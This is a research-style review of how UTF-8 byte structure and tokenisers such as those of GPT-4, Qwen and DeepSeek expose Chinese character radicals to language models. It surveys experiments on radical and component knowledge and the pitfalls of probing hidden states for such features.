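The first two bytes of a Chinese character in UTF-8 change every 64 code points, regardless of where the characters under each radical start and end. The characters 腿 (tuǐ, leg) and 膊 (bó, arm) have the same radical and are only 11 code points apart, but a boundary falls between them, so 腿 begins E8 85 and 膊 begins E8 86. Characters with different radicals can also share their first two bytes. 骆 (luò, camel) has the horse radical and 骶 (dǐ, tailbone) has the bone radical, but both begin E9 AA because the simplified horse characters end and the bone characters begin within the same group of 64.

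Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, used 4,895 characters from a database of Chinese words to measure how often characters that begin with the same bytes also share a radical. Two characters chosen at random had the same radical about 2% of the time. This rose to 11% for characters with the same first byte and 84% for those with the same first two bytes. The first byte alone is a poor predictor of the radical because the main Unicode block of Chinese characters has only six possible first bytes, E4 to E9, as *Bit-level BPE* (2025) shows.

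A character's UTF-8 bytes carry information about its dictionary radical, even where that radical gives the sound and not the meaning, as in 舅 (maternal uncle). The bytes can also separate radicals that look the same. Unicode puts 肿 (swollen) under "flesh", with bytes E8 82 BF, and 期 (a period of time) under "moon", with bytes E6 9C 9F, although both characters contain 月. Simplified and traditional forms of a character can also differ in their first two bytes, as with 铜 (E9 93) and its traditional form 銅 (E9 8A).

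Unicode groups these characters by written radical rather than meaning, so 骄 (arrogant) has the same first two UTF-8 bytes as 骆 (camel), although its horse radical doesn't indicate its meaning. This weakens the earlier test for the written metal radical, which a feature passes if it responds to 错 (wrong) but not to 汞 (mercury). The bytes also separate these two characters, because Unicode places 错 (E9 94 99) among the metal-radical characters and 汞 (E6 B1 9E) among the water-radical ones. Passing the test therefore shows that a feature doesn't represent meaning alone, but it doesn't rule out leakage from the bytes.

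### Byte-pair encoding and the units a model receives

Most large language models receive text as tokens, which can each span several bytes. Their tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary of tokens from a large sample of text. It starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. It then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and adds that token to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, usually between 100,000 and 250,000 tokens. To tokenise new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order.

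The procedure ignores meaning and character boundaries, but it tends to produce tokens that match radicals. Up to 64 characters contribute to the count of the byte pair E9 93, so the pair can become a token even if none of those characters is common. A character's third byte is merged with the pair only if that particular character is frequent enough. In GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, 茶 (chá, tea) and 茎 (jīng, stem) both begin with a token for E8 8C, which covers part of the grass radical's range. Its successor, GPT-4o, has a vocabulary twice as large and encodes 茶 as a single token, but still splits the rarer 茎 into two.

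| What the model receives | Example | What this reveals about the radical |
|---|---|---|
| Three single-byte tokens | 骆 (camel) in GPT-4: E9, AA, 86 | A weak hint from the first byte, a strong one from the first two together |
| A two-byte token and a one-byte token | 茎 (stem) in GPT-4o: E8 8C, 8E | Usually the radical |
| One token for the whole character | 茶 (tea) in GPT-4o | Nothing |
| One token for several characters | 大模型 ("large model") in early Qwen models | Nothing, and the separate characters are hidden too |

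A token for a whole character gives the model no information about the radical, even though the character's bytes still follow radical order. The model uses the token's number only to look up an embedding, so the embeddings of tokens with neighbouring numbers are no more alike at the start of training than any others. The same holds for the Chinese BERT models that give each character its own token. A model could still learn a character's bytes from text such as web addresses, where 铜 often appears as %E9%93%9C, but it would have to memorise them like any other fact about the character.

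A token that covers several characters hides the characters themselves as well as their radicals. *CharPoet* (2024) asked three of the first Qwen chat models which characters certain tokens contain, such as the three in 大模型, and found that they clearly lacked this knowledge. More recent models mostly don't have this problem. Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, made no mistakes when asked to spell out Chinese words character by character. It must have learned which characters its tokens contain from text, since the input still doesn't show them.

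Starting from bytes is a convention, and Zheng and Zhou (2026) point out in *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* that a tokeniser for Chinese could start from whole characters instead. They built one. Such a tokeniser would give a model no information about radicals. *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (2021) instead builds tokens from units smaller than a character, so that a small set of units can spell thousands of characters. A model trained on these tokens would receive information about the parts of characters directly, so finding that information in its hidden states would be much less surprising.

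### What Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models receive

Qwen models receive nearly all Chinese characters whole. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the developers started from GPT-4's vocabulary and added common Chinese characters and words, bringing the total to about 152,000 tokens. The vocabulary stayed close to that size through Qwen3. Kim and Jung found that 8,804 Chinese characters have their own token in Qwen2.5, compared with 2,527 in GPT-4o. China's official list of standard characters has 8,105 entries, but the two sets only partly overlap because Qwen's tokens also cover traditional and Japanese forms.

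Many of Qwen's Chinese tokens contain more than one character. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) counts about 25,000 Chinese tokens in Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. If that count is comparable with Kim and Jung's, roughly two thirds of these tokens contain more than one character.

The newer Qwen3.8 has a larger vocabulary of 248,077 tokens. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report that 64% of its tokens on Chinese Wikipedia are single characters and that 99.4% of Chinese characters are never split into single-byte tokens. The 99.4% is probably a share of all character occurrences, not of distinct characters. The remaining 0.6% would then be mostly rare characters, and could include many different ones.

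Less is known about DeepSeek's tokeniser. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* counts about 35,000 Chinese tokens in the roughly 130,000-token vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3 and R1. That is several times the number of characters in everyday use, so most of these tokens must be words or phrases. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the same tokeniser apart from a few special tokens. Neither source gives the number of characters that the tokeniser splits, but running it on a list of characters would show this.

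The vocabulary of Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leans further towards long Chinese tokens. Gubler (2026) ran seven tokenisers on two megabytes of Chinese web text in *Tokka-Bench*. Kimi K2 averaged 0.67 tokens per character, or about one and a half characters per token. It used 42,000 different tokens in the sample, compared with 6,500 for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Later Kimi models may have different vocabularies.

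For common characters, then, the tokens give these models no information about the radical. If a Qwen model represents the metal radical in 铜, it probably learned about the radical from the contexts in which people use the character or from texts that describe the character. For rare characters, the tokens may reveal the radical.

### Haslett's experiments on shared tokens

Haslett tested whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 use this information. Of the 4,895 characters in the database, GPT-4 splits 89% into multiple tokens, GPT-4o 57% and Llama 64%. Two split characters with the same first token had the same radical 70% of the time in GPT-4, 94% in GPT-4o and 92% in Llama. GPT-4's figure is lower, probably because its first token is more often a single byte, as with 骆.

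The first three experiments separated the effect of a shared token from that of a shared radical. Each item had a key character and four partners. One partner shared both the key character's radical and its first token, one shared only the radical, one shared only the first token, and one shared neither. Haslett matched the four partners as closely as possible on how common they are. In the following item from the GPT-4o set, the key character is 骆 (camel).

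| | Same first token as 骆 (E9 AA) | Different first token |
|---|---|---|
| **Same radical (horse)** | 骐 qí, spotted horse: E9 AA + 90 | 驸 fù, extra horse: E9 A9 + B8 |
| **Different radical** | 骶 dǐ, tailbone: E9 AA + B6 | 隼 sǔn, falcon: E9 9A + BC |

A model would treat the two characters in each row alike if it used their radicals and ignored the tokens, and the two in each column alike if it relied entirely on the first token.

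In the first experiment, Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama whether the two characters in each pair contain the same semantic radical. Haslett measured the probability that GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave to "Yes", and the share of "Yes" answers for Llama. There were 1,286 pairs per condition for GPT-4, 130 for GPT-4o and 204 for Llama. All three models usually said yes when the pair shared both the radical and a token, and no when it shared neither. When the pair shared only one of the two, the influence of the token made the answers less accurate. GPT-4o and Llama were more likely to say yes to pairs that shared only a token than to pairs that shared only a radical.

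In a regression, a shared first token raised the probability of "Yes" by about 22 percentage points in GPT-4, 54 in GPT-4o and 43 in Llama, while a shared radical raised it by about 57, 37 and 19 points. These figures assume the variable coding described in the paper's text. The table captions give values a tenth as large, but those would imply effects of only a few points, too small to fit the large differences between conditions. The token seems to matter more in GPT-4o and Llama, but the choice of characters may explain this. Those two models split fewer characters than GPT-4 does, so their test pairs contained rarer ones, and a model has less other knowledge of rare characters to draw on.

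Characters with the same first token may also be closer in meaning, which could explain the token's effect. Haslett controlled for this with FastText, an older method that represents each character by the contexts in which it appears and has no access to the bytes of single characters. The effect remained, and it was strongest for pairs with dissimilar meanings. All three models also answered better than the tokens alone would allow, so they had some information about radicals from a source other than the tokens.

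The second experiment asked the models to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the characters in the same pairs are in meaning, without mentioning radicals. Pairs with the same first token got higher ratings, by about a quarter of a point in GPT-4o and three quarters of a point in Llama, after controlling for FastText similarity and the radical. GPT-4 showed the effect too, but the size of the effect is unclear because the figures in the paper's table are inconsistent.

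In the third experiment, the models had to pick the odd one out of five characters. Four shared a radical and a first token, and the fifth was one of the four kinds of partner. If those four were 骆 (camel), 骏 (jùn, good horse), 骝 (liú, reddish horse) and 骄 (arrogant), a model that relied only on meaning might well pick 骄. All three models were roughly 29 to 46 percentage points less likely to pick the fifth character if it began with the same token as the rest. As in the first experiment, a shared token influenced GPT-4o and Llama more than a shared radical did.

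### Whole-character tokens compared with single bytes

The fourth and fifth experiments are the most relevant to Chinese-trained models because they tested characters that have their own token. Haslett compared these with characters that a tokeniser splits into three single bytes. Llama splits only three of the 4,895 characters that way, so the comparison covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The fourth experiment repeated the question about shared radicals, and the fifth repeated the odd-one-out task with a target whose radical differed from that of the other four characters.

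| Mean probability of the right answer | GPT-4, three tokens | GPT-4, one token | GPT-4o, three tokens | GPT-4o, one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when the radicals match | .986 | .219 | .999 | .432 |
| Picks the character with the different radical | .987 | .409 | .998 | .589 |

Both models did far worse on one-token characters, even though these are much more common in text and models should therefore do better on them. For example, GPT-4 would usually give the wrong answer to a question about 时 (shí, time) and 星 (xīng, star), which both contain the sun radical 日. The GPT-4o figures for three-token characters, however, come from only 17 pairs and 9 groups.

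The near-perfect scores for three-token characters may not reflect knowledge of the radical. Nearly all such characters that share a radical also share their first byte, and Haslett notes that this made it impossible to vary the two separately. A model that answered yes whenever the first bytes matched would do very well on pairs with the same radical. It would also wrongly answer yes to many pairs with different radicals, since characters with the same first byte share a radical only 11% of the time. The models answered yes far less often to the experiment's pairs with different radicals, but Haslett chose those pairs largely at random, so many would have had different first bytes. The first experiment is better evidence on this point, and there the models often answered yes to characters that shared a first byte but not a radical.

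Haslett treats the shared byte as part of the information that shorter tokens give a model, and concludes that longer tokens hide useful information about word form. That reading is reasonable for judging how well a model performs. For the question of separate features, it matters more that a model can appear to represent a character's radical when it is mainly responding to a token.

A sixth experiment found a similar effect of tokenisation outside Chinese, with word endings in 12 European languages. When five words had the same grammatical ending but one had a different last token from the other four, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked that word as the odd one out 34% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

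The study didn't test any model trained mainly on Chinese, and Haslett notes that Qwen splits characters very rarely, so the results may not hold for Qwen. It presented characters alone, without the context that would normally help a model interpret them. It also measured only the models' answers, not their hidden states. Haslett leaves open whether shared tokens affect the models each time they process a character or shaped what the models learned during training.

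### Models that read only bytes

Some models have no learned vocabulary and receive every character as bytes. ByT5, a Google model from 2021, was an early example. More recent designs such as BLT and H-Net run faster by grouping the bytes into longer patches inside the network. All these models receive the hint about the radical with every Chinese character. *Between words and characters* (2021) argues that reading bytes should still count as tokenisation, because it relies on a fixed scheme inherited from Unicode. The radical hint is one effect of that scheme.

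How much the first byte reveals about the radical also depends on the encoding. Kim and Jung propose a tokeniser that stores Chinese characters as two bytes in UTF-16, with the faster-changing byte first. 铜 then becomes DC 94, and most of the information about the radical moves from the start of the character's bytes to the end. If the two bytes were in the opposite order, the first byte would be more informative than in UTF-8. *The Right Byte First* (2026) notes that the main Chinese block would then have 82 possible first bytes instead of six.

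Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison in a Chinese-trained model. They took a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters, removed all tokens except the 256 single bytes and some special symbols, and trained it further on Chinese and English text. The original and byte versions then answered 200 questions of each type about Chinese characters, without reasoning first.

| Task | Original Qwen3.8 | Byte version |
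|---|---|---|
| Name the radical | 71.5% | 76.5% |
| Count the strokes | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Give the pronunciation in pinyin | 98.0% | 91.5% |
| Pick the character that sounds the same, out of four | 96.5% | 57.5% |

The radical score rose slightly while the scores for pronunciation and stroke count fell. This would be expected if the bytes supply information about the radical but not about the other properties, which the model had to relearn for each three-byte sequence. But the evidence is weak, because a five-point gain on 200 questions could easily be chance, and the radical score fell from 72% to 64% on 100 questions when the models could reason before answering. Some of those answers were cut off in both versions.

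The large drop on the sound task also needs careful interpretation. The byte version chose the first option in 71 of its 85 wrong answers, so it was mostly defaulting to that option when uncertain. Its pinyin score of 91.5% shows that it could still identify how most characters sound.

The original scored 71.5% even though Qwen3.8 receives nearly all characters whole, so it must have learned most of the radicals it got right in some other way. A poor result for whole-character tokens in GPT-4 therefore doesn't mean that Chinese-trained models have no information about the radicals of such characters.

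### What this means for tests inside a model

If a tokeniser splits characters, a direction in the hidden states that appears to represent the radical may only represent a shared token. Suppose a model received 铜 (copper) as the bytes E9 93 followed by 9C, and 铂 (platinum) as E9 93 followed by 82. Models such as Qwen and DeepSeek process text from left to right, so after the same preceding text, the two characters would have identical hidden states at their first token. A probe there could learn to identify the metal radical but could not distinguish 同 from 白. This might look like a radical feature that is separate from the phonetic component, when the model had not yet received enough of the character to identify it.

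Measuring at the last token avoids that problem but not the leakage, because the model can carry information forward from the earlier token. Researchers therefore need to know how well the tokens alone predict the radical. Haslett's figure of 84% gives a rough idea. If two characters with the same first two bytes share a radical 84% of the time, then a table of the most common radical for each two-byte prefix would be right for at least 84% of those characters. A probe that identified the radicals of split characters with 84% accuracy would do no better than this table. There is no comparable table for the phonetic component, so comparing raw scores for the two components would favour the radical.

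The simplest precaution is to report results separately for each type of token. Characters with their own token are the cleanest test, because any information about the radical must come from training and not from the input. For split characters, the training and test sets should not share first tokens, or the probe could succeed by recognising those tokens. Pairs like those in Haslett's first experiment are also useful. A real radical feature should group 骆 (camel) with 驸 (extra horse) despite their different first tokens, and should separate 骆 from 骶 (tailbone) even when they share a first token.

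When a tokeniser encodes a multi-character word as a single token, no position in the token sequence corresponds to any one of its characters. A researcher can usually avoid this by choosing a context in which the character gets its own token, and checking the tokeniser's output before measuring anything.

These precautions conflict with the need to test rare characters. Such characters would give the best evidence that a model uses components, because it is less likely to have memorised their meaning and pronunciation, but they are also the ones that tokenisers split. Splitting does little harm to tests of the phonetic component, since the pieces barely hint at it. Tests of the radical are harder, because the model may know common characters as wholes, while the tokens of rare ones may reveal the radical. The most useful characters are uncommon in text but still have their own token. Qwen's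 large set of single-character tokens probably includes many of them.

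## What models can say about components, and how they could have learned it

Asking a model to name a character's parts is the simplest way to find out what it knows about them, as in the test where Qwen3.8 named most radicals correctly. In older tests, models had to name every part of a character, and most did far worse on the second part than on the first.

### Naming every part of a character

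In *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, Wu, Stratos and Xu listed the components of 14,648 characters. They call any large component a "radical", whatever its function. They asked models to name a character's components in order from top to bottom, left to right and outside to inside. For 花 (huā, flower), the answer should give the meaning part 艹 (grass), then the sound part 化 (huà). In a reverse task, the models had to name the character from its components and their positions. Each text-only model answered questions about 1,000 randomly chosen characters per task.

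| Correct answers (%) | First component | Second component | Third component | Character from its components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 70.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4 | 57.9 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 38.8 |
| Baichuan-13B | 33.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 17.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Ernie-4, with images | 41.0 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 71.8 |
| Always the most common answer | 5.6 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

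Claude 3, a 2024 model from Anthropic, named the first component of 70% of characters but the second component of only 6%. Qwen-7B, an early Qwen model, did much worse overall but also named the first component more often than the second. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may associate the first component with the character's meaning, since it is often the semantic radical. If so, models have learned more about radicals than about phonetic components.

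### Whether models really know radicals better

The phonetic component sometimes comes first, as in 鸦 (crow) and 想 (to think). Comparing such characters with ones like 铜 (copper), where the radical comes first, would separate position from function, but the published scores are averages for each position.

Models also do best on the first item when they spell English words. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) had four models of about 7 billion parameters spell English tokens letter by letter. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did steadily worse on later letters, but still exceeded 70% on the fifth. Order could therefore explain part of the decline in Chinese, but probably not a fall from 70% to 6%.

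The scoring probably explains more of it. Wu and colleagues scored each position separately, so a model that split a character differently from their list could be marked wrong at every position after the first. Suppose the list splits 花 into 艹 (the grass radical) and 化, but a model also splits 化 and answers 艹, 亻 and 匕. Its first component would count as right and its second as wrong. The list also contains some unnatural splits, because Wu and colleagues broke some components that standard input methods can't produce into smaller pieces. Most radicals are easy to type, so this problem should mainly affect the other components.

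The scores for the third component are a sign that the models didn't divide characters the way the list does. Always giving the most common third component would be right 7.6% of the time, yet no text-only model reached 1%. Models that stopped after two components, or split characters in other places, would score this low even if they knew the parts fairly well.

Scores also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-3.5's score on the first component fell from 52% to 5% when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and Claude 3's fell from 70% to 9% when the prompt added an image of the character. Neither change should remove a model's knowledge of radicals, so the scores partly reflect how models responded to the prompt, or how well GPT-3.5, which extracted the answers from their replies, handled the different formats. Each score is also the best of five attempts, so it somewhat overstates the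 model's ability.

First components are also easier to guess, because a few radicals are very common. Qwen-7B scored 17.3% on first components, three times the score from always guessing the most common one. Its 0.9% on second components was no better than guessing that way. GPT-4 had a further advantage because, as Haslett found, it splits most characters into tokens that often reveal the radical.

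The reverse task suggests that models have learned more about second components than they can list. Claude 3 identified 40% of characters from their components, which would be difficult if it had learned the second component of only 6%. The comparison is inexact because the characters in the reverse task were more common.

However, scoring can't account for the whole gap. Ernie-4, a model from the Chinese company Baidu that saw images of the characters, named the second component almost as often as the first. It answered only 100 questions per task, but its results show that a model can match the list beyond the first position. Text-only models therefore probably know first components better, though by less than the raw scores suggest. No one appears to have tested whether this is because first components are usually radicals.

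Wu and colleagues also tested whether components help models work out a word's part of speech. Ernie-Lite, a smaller Baidu model, lost 2.1 points on one dataset when it had to find the components itself, but gained 5.7 when the prompt supplied the right ones. This suggests that models can use components they can't reliably identify, but the gains are hard to interpret. With the components supplied, GPT-3.5 correctly labelled about 692 of 1,000 words, up from 609, but it examined the components in only 123 cases. Unless it had previously got nearly all of those 123 wrong, much of the gain must have come from words whose components it didn't examine, perhaps because the longer prompt helped in other ways.

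### Recognising a component is easier than listing them

*EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) tested open models on splitting characters into components, combining components into characters, and identifying whether a character contains a given component. Each prompt included four worked examples.

| Correct answers for Chinese (%) | List the components | Name the character | Say whether it contains a component |
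|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 16.4 | 22.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.4 | 7.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 1.8 | 11.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.0 | 2.5 | 81.1 |

The larger Qwen model split Chinese words into characters correctly 98% of the time, so its difficulties were with the components inside characters. Google's Gemma 2 did best on the yes-or-no questions but did not correctly list the components of any character.

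Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right if the two answers were equally common, so the scores are less impressive than they look. Models can also infer some answers from a character's meaning. Edman and colleagues point out that models can probably detect 木 (tree) in 樟 (zhāng, camphor tree) more easily than 章 (zhāng, chapter), its phonetic component. A model could correctly answer that 樟 contains 木 just from the fact that camphor is a tree, without having learned how the character is written.

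The listing scores, however, may be too low. Edman and colleagues describe the components as Kangxi radicals, the 214 used in dictionaries. Their own example splits 晚 (wǎn, evening) into 日 (sun) and 免 (miǎn, to avoid), but 免 is not one of the 214. A model that took the term literally and broke 免 down further would presumably be marked wrong.

*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded character splitting more leniently, accepting any of up to four listed decompositions. It used 2,500 common characters. On splitting and combining, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 85%, DeepSeek-R1 72% and Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters 37%. People scored 98%. These figures combine Chinese with English and Korean, where the tasks are probably easier. In English, for example, models had to assemble "irritation" from "irrit", "on" and "ati". The scores for Chinese alone could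 therefore be well below these averages.

In a second TASE task, models counted how many times a component appeared across several characters, such as 合 (hé, to join) in 盒答鸽拿操. The answer is four, since only the last character lacks it. 合 indicates the sound in 盒 (hé, box) and 鸽 (gē, pigeon), but not in 拿 (ná, to take), so counting correctly requires knowing the characters' shapes but not what the component does in each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78% on counting tasks across the three languages.

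Zhao and colleagues blame such failures on "tokenizer blindness", meaning that tokens hide the internal structure of words and characters. The hypothesis explains why these tasks are harder for models than for people, but o3 scored 85%, so tokens don't make them impossible. Training on automatically generated exercises raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters from 17% to 26% on splitting and combining.

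All these scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they are probably a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. No published study appears to have tested those newer models on text-only decomposition. In *VocalBench-zh* (2025), speech models failed most questions that required reasoning about characters, but they had to answer in conversation, which may have made the task harder.

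*CNM-BERT* (2026) used Wu and colleagues' dataset to test small BERT-style models. Models given only tokens scored at most 7.4 out of 100 on the radicals of characters outside their vocabulary. Such low scores were almost inevitable, because these models normally receive the same placeholder for every unknown character. The result is not evidence about characters that have their own token.

### How text can teach a model about written form

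Dictionaries list the parts of characters. *Shuowen Jiezi* describes 铜 (copper) as a red metal and adds the formula 从金同声, roughly "belongs with metal, sounds like 同". A model could learn both components and their functions from this entry. Online dictionaries also list radicals, and decomposition databases pair 铜 with ⿰钅同. These sources cover even rare characters, though the entry for a rare character may appear only a few times in the training data.

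People also describe characters in conversation, especially to distinguish names that sound alike. Someone called Zhāng might say 弓长张, "the Zhāng with bow and long", or 立早章, "the Zhāng with stand and early". Such phrases appear in dialogue, fiction and advice on names. They describe what a character looks like, which may differ from its traditional analysis. *Shuowen Jiezi* divides 章 into 音 (sound) and 十 (ten), but the phrase divides it into 立 and 早, which splits 音. A model that learned mostly from such phrases would therefore pick up different parts than one that learned from dictionaries.

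Riddles work similarly. In one traditional riddle, the clue is 千里相逢, "meeting across a thousand miles", and the answer is 重 (zhòng, heavy), which looks like 千 (thousand) combined with 里 (mile). TASE included character riddles, and across its three languages o3 solved 52% of the riddles and people solved 46%. Internet users also split characters for fun or to get past filters, writing 弓虽 for 强 (qiáng, strong), for example. The surrounding words make the intended character obvious, so a model can learn which parts belong to it.

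Models could also learn about components less directly, from spelling mistakes. People often write 帐户 instead of 账户 (zhànghù, account). 帐 (curtain) and 账 (account) have different radicals but share the phonetic component 长 (cháng), and both are pronounced zhàng. When writers confuse two characters, the characters appear in the same contexts, which may make their embeddings more alike. This could make characters in the same phonetic family more similar, but it would be hard to tell whether the shared component or the shared sound was the cause, because people who type in pinyin also confuse characters that sound the same but share no component.

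Input codes can separate the radical from the phonetic. Wubi is a method of typing characters by their shapes, and many online dictionaries list its codes. 铜 is QMGK, 桐 (paulownia) is SMGK and 洞 (cave) is IMGK. The first letter stands for the metal, wood or water radical, and MGK for 同. A model that had memorised enough codes could in principle work out which characters share a component. But each key represents several shapes, so the codes are ambiguous, and few ordinary texts contain them.

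Wu and colleagues ran a small experiment on such codes. They trained GPT-3.5 to identify a character's layout, such as left-right or top-bottom, from different encodings. It was right 40% of the time with Unicode numbers, 44% with lists of strokes, and 12% with Wubi, which is about what random guessing among the eight possible layouts would achieve. Unicode numbers probably worked better than Wubi because characters with the same radical, which often have the same layout, have nearby numbers. The experiment tested only layout, so Wubi codes might still help a model learn components.

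The most widespread source of information about components is the link between radicals and meaning. A model that already groups metals by meaning could learn from a dictionary that a few of their characters contain 钅, and it can then guess that the others do too. The guess would be right for 铂 (platinum) but wrong for 汞 (mercury), which has the water radical.

Learning more than this about the form of characters may do little to improve a model's text predictions. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026) compared models given images of characters with models given only token numbers. The image models were two to three times as accurate during the first 1% of training, but both kinds ended up equally good at predicting text. Either the token models eventually learned whatever useful information the images contained, or that information stopped being useful once a model had seen enough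 examples of each character.

### What English tokens reveal about learning letters

English-language models face a similar problem, because a token such as "the" doesn't show its letters. In *What Do Tokens Know About Their Characters and How Do They Know It?* (2022), Kaushal and Mahowald trained classifiers to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. They found that larger models carried more information about letters. Sato and Sasano (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that the accuracies in the earlier paper's main table apply only to the letter z. They repeated the test for all letters and compared tokens of equal length, since longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. Accuracy was 84% for GPT-J and 76% for GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing.

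Sato and Sasano then trained small models on altered English text to find out where this knowledge comes from. In one version, they replaced each vocabulary item with a fixed random string, so "she" might always become "wij". This kept the grammar and the relations between words but removed any link between spelling and meaning. In another, they replaced each occurrence of a letter with a random one, which destroyed the words.

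| Accuracy at detecting letters (%) | Tokens are words or parts of words | Every token is a whole word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Fixed random string for each item | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Random letters throughout | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The whole-word column is the closest parallel to a Chinese model with one token per character. The English model in that column never received any spelling information, yet its embeddings contained some information about letters. This effect disappeared when random strings replaced the real words, so it must have come from regular links between spelling and meaning or grammar. For example, many English words ending in "ing" have a similar grammatical role. The embeddings of smaller tokens contained information about letters even in meaningless text, because the rules for merging letters into tokens affect which tokens can follow one another.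 This second effect should matter little for components, since tokenisers don't build Chinese characters from their components.

Semantic radicals provide the kind of link that the whole-word model used, but phonetic components don't, because characters that share one usually have unrelated meanings. A model should therefore learn more about radicals than about phonetic components from ordinary text, except where the text reveals pronunciation or describes characters directly. This prediction is based on English, and the accuracy in the whole-word model was only 11 points above chance.

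### The ChineseBabyLM challenge

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides more controlled evidence from Chinese. It reports on a competition in which 18 teams trained models from scratch on at most 102 million Chinese words. This limit makes it possible to see what a model learns when its training text contains little information about characters. About two thirds of the official text was film and television subtitles, according to the Chinese BabyLM website, and most of the rest came from children's books, exam material and everyday speech.

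The character tests used pairs of sentences, one true and one false. A model passed a pair if it scored the true sentence higher, so guessing would be right half the time. In one pair, the true sentence stated that the outer part of 阁 (gé, pavilion) is 门 (door), and the false one stated that it is 包 (bag). Other pairs gave two components and named the right or wrong character for them. The pronunciation pairs stated that two characters sound exactly the same, which is true of 交 and 郊 (both jiāo) but false of 交 and 销 (xiāo). There were two sets of 2,000 pairs for structure and two for pronunciation, and the main score is the average of the four.

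| System | Score on the character tests | Relevant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Four baselines with 14 million parameters | 50.7–52.5 | Official text only |
| BERT-base-Chinese | 57.1 | Much more training text |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.2 | Much more training text |
| TUM Campus Heilbronn | 75.5 | Received sound codes instead of characters |
| KADeBERTa-v2 | 81.5 | Added facts about characters |
| BabyDragon-v4 | 91.6 | Added facts, plus training to predict pinyin |

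The small baselines scored barely above chance. Song and colleagues conclude that ordinary child-directed text largely lacks this knowledge, so developers have to supply it. That is plausible, but the models could also have scored low because they didn't understand unusual statements about characters. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters and was trained on vastly more text, did only modestly better. Its average may also hide a difference between its scores on structure and pronunciation.

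The winning team, BabyDragon, added 6.8 million words of generated facts about pronunciation, character structure and grammar, about 7% of its training text. Its model generalised well to pairs of homophones that the added facts hadn't mentioned. Its knowledge of how characters decompose depended much more on whether the facts covered the character.

This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned a general rule about phonetic components. If it knew that 交 and 郊 are both pronounced jiāo, it could recognise them as homophones without having seen them compared or knowing anything about their shapes, including that 郊 contains 交. Decomposition has no such shortcut, because knowing the parts of other characters doesn't reveal that 阁 contains 门 and 各 (gè), although the meaning or sound of 阁 might help a model guess.

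Facts about pronunciation mainly improved the judgments of the second-placed system, KADeBERTa-v2, about sound, and facts about structure mainly improved those about structure. If the model had used phonetic components to work out pronunciation, learning that 郊 contains 交 should also have helped it judge that the two characters sound alike. The results suggest that it mostly learned two separate sets of facts. However, it was a small model tested on common characters, and a larger one might connect them.

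An average score well above chance on the character tests need not reflect any knowledge of components. The third-placed system, which averaged 75.5, replaced each character with a two-symbol code for its initial consonant and, roughly, its tone and syllable length. The model could therefore answer many of the pronunciation questions by comparing codes, although it received almost no information about written form. Perfect scores on pronunciation and chance scores on structure would give nearly the same average, 75.

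### Why correct answers do not show separate features

A model could answer every question about components from memory. It could store the fact that 铜 consists of 钅 and 同 in the same way as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. To retrieve it, the model needs to recognise the character and the question. It doesn't need a direction for the metal radical that 铜 shares with 铂, or one for the 同 that 铜 shares with 桐. A model could therefore score perfectly on decomposition by representing each character as a whole and memorising a list of its parts.

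Mistakes can be more revealing. A model that wrongly claims mercury (汞) contains the metal radical is probably relying on the character's meaning. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what an unfamiliar character meant, it sometimes mentioned radicals but named the wrong ones. Evidently, it had learned that people explain characters by their radicals, but it couldn't identify the radicals in the characters it was given.

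Wrong answers don't rule out internal features either. A model might represent the metal radical and use it to predict text without having learned to name it. The ChineseBabyLM baselines could have failed for this reason, since their training text contained few sentences about the parts of characters.

The English spelling experiments show that looking inside a model while it answers can also mislead. Hiraoka and Inui used classifiers to identify a token's letters from its embedding, choosing a more flexible kind because a linear classifier couldn't extract this information. For three of their four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the classifiers identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but later letters less well. In the final layers, their classifiers identified letters in every position almost perfectly. But they took those hidden states from the point just before the model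 wrote each letter, so the classifiers were largely detecting the answer that the model was about to give. The same would happen if a researcher measured a Chinese model while it was listing the parts of 铜 (copper). To find out whether the model represents those parts when it reads 铜 in an ordinary sentence, the researcher would have to measure its hidden states there, with no question about components in the prompt.

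## Testing for the semantic radical with probes

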